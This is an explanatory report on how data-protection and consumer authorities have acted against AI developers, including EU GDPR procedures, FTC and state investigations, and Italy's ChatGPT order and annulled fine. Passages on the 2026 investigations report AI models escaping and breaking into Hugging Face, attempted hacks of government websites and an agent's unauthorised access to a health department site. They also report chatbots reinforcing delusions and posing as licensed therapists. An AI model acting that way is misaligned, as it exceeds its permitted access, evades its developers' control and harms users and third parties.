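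A company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides why and how it uses personal data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office counts instead. In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board added that a European headquarters qualifies only if it makes such decisions itself. An authority could therefore ask whether an American developer's staff in Dublin decide how to train a model or only approve decisions made in San Francisco, and the developer would have to prove that the Dublin staff decide.

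A company with no European establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it in its own country. OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's authority recognised that company as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, according to PPC Land. The change also affected pending cases, because the Board had said in 2019 that an authority must pass a case to the new lead authority if the company acquires a main establishment before the authority makes a final decision.

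A developer can therefore partly choose its main regulator by choosing where to put its European headquarters, even after an investigation has begun. Companies have good commercial reasons to pick Dublin, and the Rome court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. Still, the rule benefits companies that base themselves where enforcement is slow.

Other authorities have four weeks to object to the lead authority's draft decision. If the lead authority doesn't accept a serious objection, the Board decides by a two-thirds vote, normally within one or two months. The Board used this procedure to make Ireland increase its fine against WhatsApp. A national authority can also keep a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, unless the lead authority takes it over within three weeks, but a case about a chatbot available throughout Europe will seldom qualify.

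The rule makes a strong order harder to obtain but widens its effect. An order from the Garante protects people in Italy, whereas a ban from the lead authority can cover the whole European Economic Area.

### Urgent action by another authority

Article 66 lets an authority bypass the lead authority in exceptional circumstances. If it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can immediately adopt a measure that applies on its own territory for up to three months. It has to give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission. If three months isn't enough, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board is supposed to adopt within two weeks.

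Norway's authority used this procedure against Meta in 2023. On 14 July it temporarily banned Meta from relying on contract or legitimate interest as the legal basis for using Norwegians' data in behavioural advertising (EDPB, 2023). From 7 August Meta faced fines of one million crowns (about $90,000) a day, according to Rappler. On 26 September Norway asked the European Data Protection Board to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. The Board agreed on 27 October, and Ireland's authority imposed the wider ban on 10 November, 17 weeks after the original order.

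Norway had unusually good grounds to act against Meta. Ireland had already found in December 2022 that Meta's use of data was unlawful, and Meta hadn't shown that it had complied with the resulting orders. Ireland had also missed the deadline to deal with a Norwegian request for assistance. Under the GDPR, an authority that gets no proper answer to such a request within a month can act in its own country without proving urgency. This lets a determined authority bypass a slow lead authority after a month's wait.

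An authority worried about a new model would have no earlier finding to rely on and would have to show why the ordinary procedure was too slow. In March 2023 the Garante didn't need the Article 66 urgency procedure to act against ChatGPT, because OpenAI had no lead authority. To repeat that order today, it would ordinarily have to use the procedure, and its ban would expire after three months unless the Board stepped in.

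### Ireland's power to go to court

As lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission would usually have to finish an investigation and consult its counterparts before it imposed a ban. It has a faster route under section 134 of the Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), a consolidated text of the Irish statute. If the regulator sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's processing. The company gets notice and can argue its side. The judge can set the order to last for a fixed period or until a particular event, such as the end of the investigation.

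In an emergency, the Commission can apply to the court for an order without telling the company. It has to support the application with a sworn statement, and the order can last no more than seven working days, during which the court can hear both sides. The order takes effect as soon as the company learns of it, and an official can notify the company orally if they produce a copy.

The section 134 procedure resembles the FTC's route to an injunction, but its test is more favourable to the authority because it concentrates on whether people's rights need urgent protection. A judge would still want to see a serious case before shutting down a service that millions of people use. The Irish authority has to do more to get an order than the Garante, which can issue a ban itself, but a court order may also be harder for the company to overturn.

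The Data Protection Commission first used section 134 as lead authority in August 2024, to challenge X's training of its Grok model on Europeans' public posts. The case ended the next month, after X agreed to make permanent an undertaking it had given the court (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

### Different powers outside the EU

Under the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), Britain's Information Commission can demand information, ban processing and order erasure, much as an EU authority can. Because the UK has left the EU's one-stop-shop, a developer's base in Dublin doesn't prevent the Commission from acting.

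Canada's federal privacy commissioner can compel evidence but can't order a company to change its conduct. The commissioner publishes findings and recommendations, and has to go to the Federal Court if the company rejects them. Several provincial authorities can issue binding orders. The federal commissioner and the authorities in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos from the web for face recognition. After the company rejected their recommendations, the three provincial authorities ordered it in December 2021 to stop collecting images of people in their provinces and to delete those it held. The same four authorities later investigated ChatGPT together and reached different conclusions under their separate laws, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's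 ChatGPT*.

Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) has used stronger powers against AI training. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to immediately stop training AI on Brazilian users' data or face a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly what it was doing and to make it easier for them to object.

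| Authority | Can it order a company to stop processing? | Largest fine it can impose itself |
|---|---|---|
| Most EU authorities | Yes | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Information Commission | Yes | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Canada's federal commissioner | No, only a court can | None |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Yes | None, though courts can fine after a prosecution |
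| Quebec | Yes | C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Brazil's ANPD | Yes | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infringement |

The maximum fine from Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, is about €8 million. A large developer could easily afford that, so the ANPD's power to suspend training matters much more than its power to fine.

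## What have consumer protection complaints against AI companies achieved?

None of the best-known US complaints about AI chatbots has led to a published FTC case. CAIDP filed the first in 2023, EPIC followed in 2024, and a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about therapy chatbots in 2025. Authorities have since investigated and sued AI companies over some of the same subjects, but they have usually cited deaths, press reports or security incidents as their reasons. The visible results are mostly warnings to users and protections for teenagers. No consumer authority has publicly made a developer hold back a frontier model.

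### The GPT-4 complaint and the FTC's 2023 demand

On 13 July 2023, about 15 weeks after CAIDP filed its complaint, *The Washington Post* published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency was investigating whether OpenAI had handled privacy and data security unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had put consumers at risk of other harm, including harm to their reputations.

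The FTC asked OpenAI where it got its training data, how it assessed a model's risks before release, and what it did when ChatGPT made false statements about real people. The agency requested an account of the March 2023 leak that exposed users' payment information, and any research on how well users understood the reliability of ChatGPT's answers. It also asked about the businesses that built products on OpenAI's models.

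Much of this matches CAIDP's complaint, which also raised the leak, false answers and testing before release. But the FTC named no complainant in the demand, and it had other reasons to act. Its questions about reputations fit two cases that came to light after CAIDP filed. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against the law professor Jonathan Turley, and the radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claim that he had embezzled money. On the day the demand became public, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told a House committee that she had heard reports of chatbots revealing sensitive information and making libellous statements.

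CAIDP's complaint may well have contributed to the FTC's demand, since it gave staff a long, organised account of the problems soon after GPT-4's launch, but the public record doesn't show that it did. In the same week, CAIDP sent the agency a supplement protesting that it had heard nothing, when staff must already have drafted most of the demand. A complainant therefore can't infer much from the FTC's silence about whether the agency is acting on a complaint.

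OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would cooperate and complained that the FTC's request had begun with a leak. The FTC has never published charges, a settlement or a closing letter in the inquiry. The White House's July 2025 AI plan called for the agency to review its orders and the investigations begun under the previous administration. The agency hasn't announced whether it kept the OpenAI inquiry open after that review.

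OpenAI did not attribute any change in its products or policies to the inquiry. It also continued the kind of commercial releases that CAIDP had asked the FTC to halt, including GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024.

### EPIC's complaint

EPIC filed its complaint on 29 October 2024, a week before the presidential election. EPIC (2024) described it as building on the FTC's existing investigations of OpenAI by drawing attention to the company's partners and the apps built on its models. That was sensible, because staff can add an issue to an open case more easily than they can start a new one. It also means that if the FTC ever acts against OpenAI on this subject, outsiders will struggle to tell whether EPIC's complaint made a difference.

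The change of government hurt EPIC's case badly. EPIC had judged OpenAI partly by President Biden's executive order on AI and his White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than three months after EPIC filed. The FTC later rejected a broad version of EPIC's theory about suppliers when it cancelled its order against Rytr.

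On 16 January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a case about Snap's My AI chatbot, one of the examples in EPIC's complaint. The case did not originate with the complaint, since the FTC said it grew out of a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 privacy settlement. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman days later, opposed the referral, and the Justice Department had brought no public case by the end of 2025.

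The FTC has not published a decision on EPIC's complaint, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed a product or delayed a release because of it.

### Therapy chatbots and the FTC's companion study

In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 22 other groups complained about therapy chatbots that were already in use and made false claims an investigator could check. Users of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio can create chatbot characters, and some of these characters posed as therapists. According to the federation's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies*, the characters invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The groups called this deception and the unlicensed practice of medicine.

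The groups sent the complaint to the FTC and to the attorney general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C. It had more than 100 recipients, so no single office could end the matter by ignoring it. Including the licensing boards was clever because they already deal with people who pose as therapists and can recognise a fake licence number without a theory of AI harm. The groups asked for investigations, enforcement and guidance to stop chatbots from posing as professionals, but did not seek to halt the release of a model.

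In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI for deceptively marketing chatbots as mental health tools. He named the same two companies as the coalition's complaint and made much the same allegations, including false credentials and false promises of privacy. This is the clearest sign that a complaint may have had an effect, and it is stronger evidence than anything that followed the CAIDP or EPIC complaints. However, Paxton didn't credit the coalition, and he had been investigating Character.AI over children's safety and privacy since December 2024.

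The link to the FTC's study of companion chatbots is weaker. On 11 September 2025 the agency ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm, before and after release. It also asked how they made money from users' engagement, approved characters, enforced age limits and informed parents. The FTC's main concern was children and teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend. Fake therapists are part of that subject, but two events in August fit it better. Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI.

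The FTC would have to open a separate case to obtain an order, and it doesn't appear to have published a report from this study. Companies changed their products around that time, sometimes substantially. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 the next month, citing news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons. It was also defending lawsuits by bereaved families, so the regulators deserve only part of the credit. OpenAI's parental controls are a weaker example because the company announced them on 2 September, before the FTC sent its orders.

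Neither change fully answered the coalition's complaint, since an adult can be deceived by a fake therapist too. And neither delayed a new model.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the case as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer and privacy statutes. That month, 35 attorneys general also pressed xAI to do more to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent. The Bloomberg Law analysis said states would not wait for the federal government to act, and events later that year confirmed this.

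### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC opened its next, much broader investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide and concerned dangers to consumers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

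The official said the FTC would demand information and testimony from developers and from METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked and METR had found otherwise, investigators could use METR's records as evidence and wouldn't have to rely on the company's own account of its testing.

The FTC sent the first reported demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages, over twice the length of the 2023 demand to OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that the FTC wanted documents on privacy policies as well as on incidents, safeguards and marketing, and planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to say more about the investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas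 to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors that day.

Anthropic and OpenAI have said little about the FTC investigation, and neither responded to Reuters or Axios when the agency confirmed it. Most of Anthropic's public statements about the investigation's effects come from its share offering documents, where the company warned of costs and design changes. It also expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

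Anthropic's warnings to investors are weak evidence of what the FTC has achieved, though investors should take them seriously. A company selling shares has a legal incentive to list every possible risk, because investors can sue over one it left out. Anthropic described design changes that might come later and identified none that the FTC had already caused.

The complaint about unequal scrutiny is harder to judge. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm it, and the administration had other quarrels with the company. Earlier in October, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs had accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems. But OpenAI received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic, and executives at other companies may have received the same orders to testify. Until the FTC or the other recipients say more, there isn't enough information to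 compare how the FTC has treated the companies.

#### What prompted the investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Walker (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before this disclosure. The official who spoke to Reuters gave a slightly different account, saying that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the hack and that the hack made the issue more urgent.

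According to both accounts, the disclosure wasn't the original cause. But both came from the FTC, which has an interest in appearing to have noticed the danger before everyone else, and neither gives the reason for Ferguson's initial concern. The incidents did influence what came later, since the October demands included requests for records about them.

The record doesn't show that a complaint prompted the investigation. CAIDP and EPIC had submitted their filings to the agency years earlier, and staff may have reread them, but no official is reported to have mentioned a complaint.

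#### What the FTC might do with it

Ferguson has publicly suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct an agent in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack. Curi reported that he has also echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. But he has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

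Investigators might search the marketing materials for claims that understated a model's dangers, or for warnings that exaggerated them to gain a commercial advantage. The first kind of case could lead to better safeguards or more accurate safety claims. The second might make companies more cautious about publishing risks, which would deprive future complainants of the evidence that CAIDP relied on.

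By early December the FTC had announced no charges or settlement, and neither company had attributed a product change or delayed release to the investigation. In October the White House task force announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix security incidents, but it was responding to Anthropic's use of government systems, not to the FTC's consumer protection case.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

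Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, citing harm to children and a mass shooting at Florida State University the year before (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He sued the company and Altman on 1 June, less than eight weeks later.

When Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI, his stated reasons were harm to children and a particular crime, in which a gunman killed two people. He didn't attribute the case to an advocacy group's complaint. Prosecutors had read the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and the state opened a separate criminal investigation, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, EPIC welcomed the suit as support for its long-held position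 that no law has an exemption for AI.

Florida's deception claim covers much more than advertisements. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, overstated its ability to carry out complex tasks, and claimed to test it adequately while putting profit ahead of safety. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language, which the state says falsely represents the product as having human characteristics.

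These claims vary in strength. A statement about testing can be compared with test records. The claim about the chatbot's use of "I" is weak for adults who know they are using software, though more plausible for a young child or someone who has become dependent on the chatbot.

Florida also had to find a way to use federal children's privacy law without turning its suit into a federal case. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies in some circumstances to get a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13. Florida argued that conduct violating the federal law is also unfair under Florida law, and said expressly that it wasn't enforcing the federal statute itself. The defendants took the case to federal court anyway, and in September a judge sent it back to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends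 Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling was a procedural win for Florida and didn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

On 28 September Uthmeier filed his request for a temporary injunction on new models and on minors' use of ChatGPT, citing disclosed incidents in support. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported that he cited an Axios article published two days earlier, according to which OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. He also cited the Hugging Face hack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site.

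The motion shows how quickly a state can use new information in a case it has already filed. But most of the incidents investigated so far aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies, and the best-known victims aren't Florida consumers. The incidents are stronger evidence for the argument that OpenAI can't control its models than for a claim under Florida's trade practices law.

OpenAI replied that safety starts with what companies do themselves, and that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as under deliberation in mid-November and recorded no events after the September motion.

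### The suits by eight other states

By June, a wider group of attorneys general had begun demanding information from OpenAI. The company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The states wanted internal documents on subjects including consumer data and the safety of minors, Miller (2026) reported in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*. OpenAI told Miller that the latest version of ChatGPT had more safeguards to protect vulnerable users and direct them to help.

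On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its document demands, eight states sued OpenAI: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so a Republican administration's reluctance to regulate AI hasn't stopped the party's state officials from suing.

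The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, including mass shootings. Prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The theory has an advantage over CAIDP's general complaint about false answers because it connects a design choice to particular injuries. The states will still have to prove that the design, rather than the user's existing illness or intentions, caused those injuries.

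The attorneys general suing OpenAI filed in eight separate state courts. That costs more than one joint case, but a defeat in Iowa wouldn't bind a judge in Arkansas, and OpenAI has to defend itself under eight sets of consumer law. States have won $942 million so far with similar claims against Meta. Far fewer attorneys general are suing OpenAI than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

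*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Tim Griffin, wants $10,000 per violation, better protections for children and a pause on testing advanced models. The request about testing makes some sense, because OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, not after release. But developers find dangerous behaviour by testing for it, so an order that stopped all tests would leave them knowing less about the models they already have. Pausing only tests with internet access, or only those without outside supervision, would address the incidents more directly.

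The suits are too recent to have produced a judgment. The product change most likely to have resulted from state pressure is ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger protections and parental controls that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. By then Florida had sued and the group of states had requested documents, but OpenAI also faced dozens of private lawsuits and had been adding protections for teenagers since 2025. The states were probably one cause among several. The change made an existing product safer for some users but did not delay a new one.

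### Italy and DeepSeek's warnings

The Italian case against DeepSeek was much smaller, and its effects are easier to identify. In June 2025 Italy's AGCM opened an investigation into whether the company had warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. At the time, DeepSeek told users, in a short line of English below the chat window, that the text was AI-generated and for reference only. The AGCM thought this could leave Italian consumers without information they needed to decide whether to use the service.

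DeepSeek offered commitments, and the AGCM announced in January 2026 that it had accepted them and closed the case without a fine. The company agreed to put a clearer warning about false answers beside the chat in Italian, to explain the problem in its terms and when people sign up, and to keep working on technical ways to reduce it.

The AGCM brought about a real product change. It didn't name a complainant when it announced the investigation, so the case is poor evidence that complaints work. It is useful evidence, though, that consumer law can treat hallucinations as a failure to inform, an approach that the FTC's 2026 draft statement largely rules out for unintended errors.

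The AGCM's DeepSeek case had modest practical value. Other chatbots already displayed comparable warnings, so the investigation brought DeepSeek up to common practice. The AGCM was also improving the warnings on a service that another Italian authority, the Garante, had ordered to stop in January 2025. Better warnings do not delay releases either, and DeepSeek could have released a new model at any time during the investigation.

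### The petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners got closer to the question of releases through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have lost control under this plan. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets.

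Public Citizen had asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's charitable status in January 2024. In April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits and labour groups petitioned him to protect the charity's assets. The same month, former OpenAI employees, academics and others published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. These requests resemble administrative complaints because the campaigners asked public officials to enforce existing law against a company.

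On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. This is unusually direct evidence of the authorities' influence, because it comes from the company itself. The petitions may have strengthened the officials' position, but both offices had begun asking questions in 2024, before the April campaigns, and Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring.

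#### What the terms say about stopping a release

On 28 October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, and OpenAI accepted a series of conditions. The most important condition for releases is that the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, including by halting its release. This applies even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

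The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer, which should make it easier for the chair to oppose a profitable launch. But most of the foundation's other directors also serve on the company's board, at least at first, so the two boards aren't fully independent.

The power to stop a release also wasn't new. OpenAI had said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. But the attorneys general made this power part of a commitment to law enforcement officials, which OpenAI can't drop as easily as a policy it wrote for itself. They didn't get a vote on releases. If the committee approves a model that they consider dangerous, they would have to show that OpenAI had broken its commitments or the law to challenge the release.

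Still, no other case described here produced a written term about halting a model. The officials had leverage that consumer authorities lack, because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction and it would have been risky to do so over their objections. A model release gives the officials no such opportunity. This approach is also of little use against other developers, because Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation and never had charitable assets to protect.

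### The release OpenAI stopped in September 2026

While several of these cases were under way, OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, after the model performed poorly in safety tests. According to Walker and Lotz, it had also recently paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards and improvements in alignment.

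Florida filed its motion to restrict new models on the same day as the halt. The motion can hardly explain OpenAI's decision, which the company announced within hours of the filing and based on tests it had already run. The FTC's investigation had begun by then, but the agency confirmed it two days later, and its first reported demands for documents came more than two weeks after the halt.

Pressure from the authorities may have had a more general effect. A company already defending a state lawsuit over its safety claims has good reason not to launch a model that has just failed its tests, since the results would be powerful evidence against it. But OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to hold the model back after the Hugging Face hack, and Walker attributes the halt to the test results and mentions no order from an authority.

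Another possible explanation is that the Safety and Security Committee required the halt, or made clear that it would, as the restructuring terms allowed. The public accounts of the decision don't show whether it did. The committee's minutes would show this, and they may be among the records on safeguards that the FTC has demanded.

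## What did Italy's order against ChatGPT change, and why was the fine annulled?

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened its case against ChatGPT on its own initiative, not in response to a complaint, after press reports of a data leak. Its emergency order led OpenAI to withdraw the service from Italy. OpenAI made changes and restored the service within a month. The Garante took far longer to impose a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

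### The leak and the emergency order

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The leak may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which later imposed the fine.

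OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. It reported the leak to Ireland's authority within the 72 hours that the GDPR allows, assuming that Ireland would tell the other countries' authorities. But OpenAI didn't incorporate an Irish company until the following day. The Garante later held that a company with no European establishment had to notify each country affected.

The Garante's order of 30 March went well beyond the leak. It temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, for four reasons:

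- OpenAI hadn't properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with that data,
- it appeared to have no legal basis for using the data to train its models,
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people,
- nothing checked users' ages, although the terms of service set a minimum of 13.

All four problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and the leak prompted the Garante to examine them. OpenAI later told the Garante that it had received no complaints in the four months between the launch and the order.

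After talks with the Garante's leadership, OpenAI sent a letter of commitments. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month.

### What OpenAI changed to return

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) gives the same date for the Garante's announcement.

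| Subject | What OpenAI did | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | Explained how it used personal data in training, and put the link where people could read it before signing up | OpenAI's general website |
| Objection and erasure | Added a form for objecting to training or asking for data to be erased | Europe |
| Users' conversations | Made its existing opt-out from training easier to find | Not limited to Italy |
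| Legal basis | Named legitimate interests as its basis for training | Training in general |
| Declared age | Asked for a date of birth, refused under-13s and made older children confirm a parent's consent | Italy at least |
| Verified age | Hired an outside company, Yoti, to check ages | Italy only |

The important addition was a way for people who had never used ChatGPT to object to the use of their data. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had introduced this only after the Garante intervened. No other change is as clearly linked to the order, and this one also benefited people outside Italy. Users had already been able to opt out of the use of their conversations, through OpenAI's support staff since the launch and through an online form since February 2023.

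At first, the age checks were weaker than the Garante had asked for. It wanted OpenAI to keep out everyone who declared an age under 18, but OpenAI admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed. A child could also lie about their age. In September 2023, a day before the deadline for age verification, OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen Yoti to provide it. Users could prove their age with an identity document or with a selfie from which software estimated their age. OpenAI later replaced a third option, Yoti's own app, with a credit card check. Yoti passed on only the result of the verification. Age verification was the most demanding change, and OpenAI didn't extend it beyond Italy.

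Some of the other improvements might have come anyway. OpenAI and its lawyers had begun documenting a legal basis for training in January 2023 and had a draft by 24 February, five weeks before the order. On 25 April 2023 OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training, but its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Reuters that the feature had not come from the Italian ban. OpenAI also told the Garante that it was already preparing its Irish subsidiary before the leak. The Cross-Border Data Forum's conclusion that AI companies set up a European presence only because of pressure from authorities across Europe therefore goes too far in OpenAI's case.

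### What the order left alone

At the time, GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT and GPT-4 powered the paid one. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain either model, delete its training data or delay a successor.

The new rights mostly left the existing model unchanged. When OpenAI accepted an erasure request, it stopped ChatGPT from giving out the information and filtered the data from the training of future models, but it did not rebuild the existing one. If ChatGPT said something false about a person, OpenAI tried to correct the error through further training, and if that failed, it blocked the person's information from the answers. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting erasure where correction was technically impossible.

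OpenAI also kept its main source of training data. It told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for its models' initial training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It filtered out some sites that held a lot of personal data, but said it couldn't exclude all personal information because its models needed such information to learn how language works and answer questions.

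OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, during the investigation. At the hearing in April 2024, the Garante asked how the "turbo" models differed from the earlier ones, and OpenAI answered that they were more up to date. The 2023 conditions did not require OpenAI to get permission before putting a more capable model behind the same chatbot.

### What the Garante fined OpenAI for

The Garante sent OpenAI two rounds of questions in 2023 and notified it of formal charges on 26 January 2024. The regulator decided on the fine on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order, and announced it on 20 December. *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision* (Newman, 2026) described the fine as the first against a generative AI developer under EU data protection law.

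The total had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before the launch, for poor privacy information and for the lack of age checks,
- €5.68 million for failing to carry out the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023,
- €320,000 for failing to notify the Garante of the leak.

Well over a third of the fine concerned publicity. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with Murati, bought space in two national papers and put a page on its website. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't agreed the content with it first, as the order required, and that the campaign was too small to reach the public. Along with the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online.

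In its decision, the Garante found that OpenAI couldn't prove it had chosen a legal basis for training ChatGPT before releasing it. When it announced the fine, the Garante had made the broader claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", as quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and whether ChatGPT's false statements broke the duty of accuracy. Those two questions matter most for later models, and upholding the fine wouldn't have settled either.

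OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. However, the GDPR bases the maximum fine on worldwide turnover. The Garante put OpenAI's 2023 turnover at about €948 million, so the fine was 1.58% of that. The Garante also reasoned that the training could have affected almost anyone in Italy with information on the public web, not just the 1.8 million people there who used ChatGPT each month. The Cross-Border Data Forum's analysis also treats the amount as high, comparing it with the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, whose face recognition business is much harder to defend.

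Under Italian law, OpenAI could have closed the matter by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days, but it went to court instead. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. It also held that filing the challenge had automatically suspended the campaign.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI raised ten objections. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and didn't examine the other nine. The judgment, published as Tribunale di Roma (2026), reaches this conclusion in five steps.

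1. ChatGPT's use of personal data affected people in several countries, so the GDPR's lead authority rule applied once OpenAI had an establishment in Europe.
2. The GDPR doesn't say what happens if a company acquires one during a case. The judge followed the European Data Protection Board's 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority, treating it as an authoritative guide although it isn't binding law.
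3. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its European establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully begun formal proceedings 20 days earlier, but now had to hand them over.
4. Under the opinion, a case stays where it is only if the authority has already adopted its final decision. The Garante didn't do so until November 2024.
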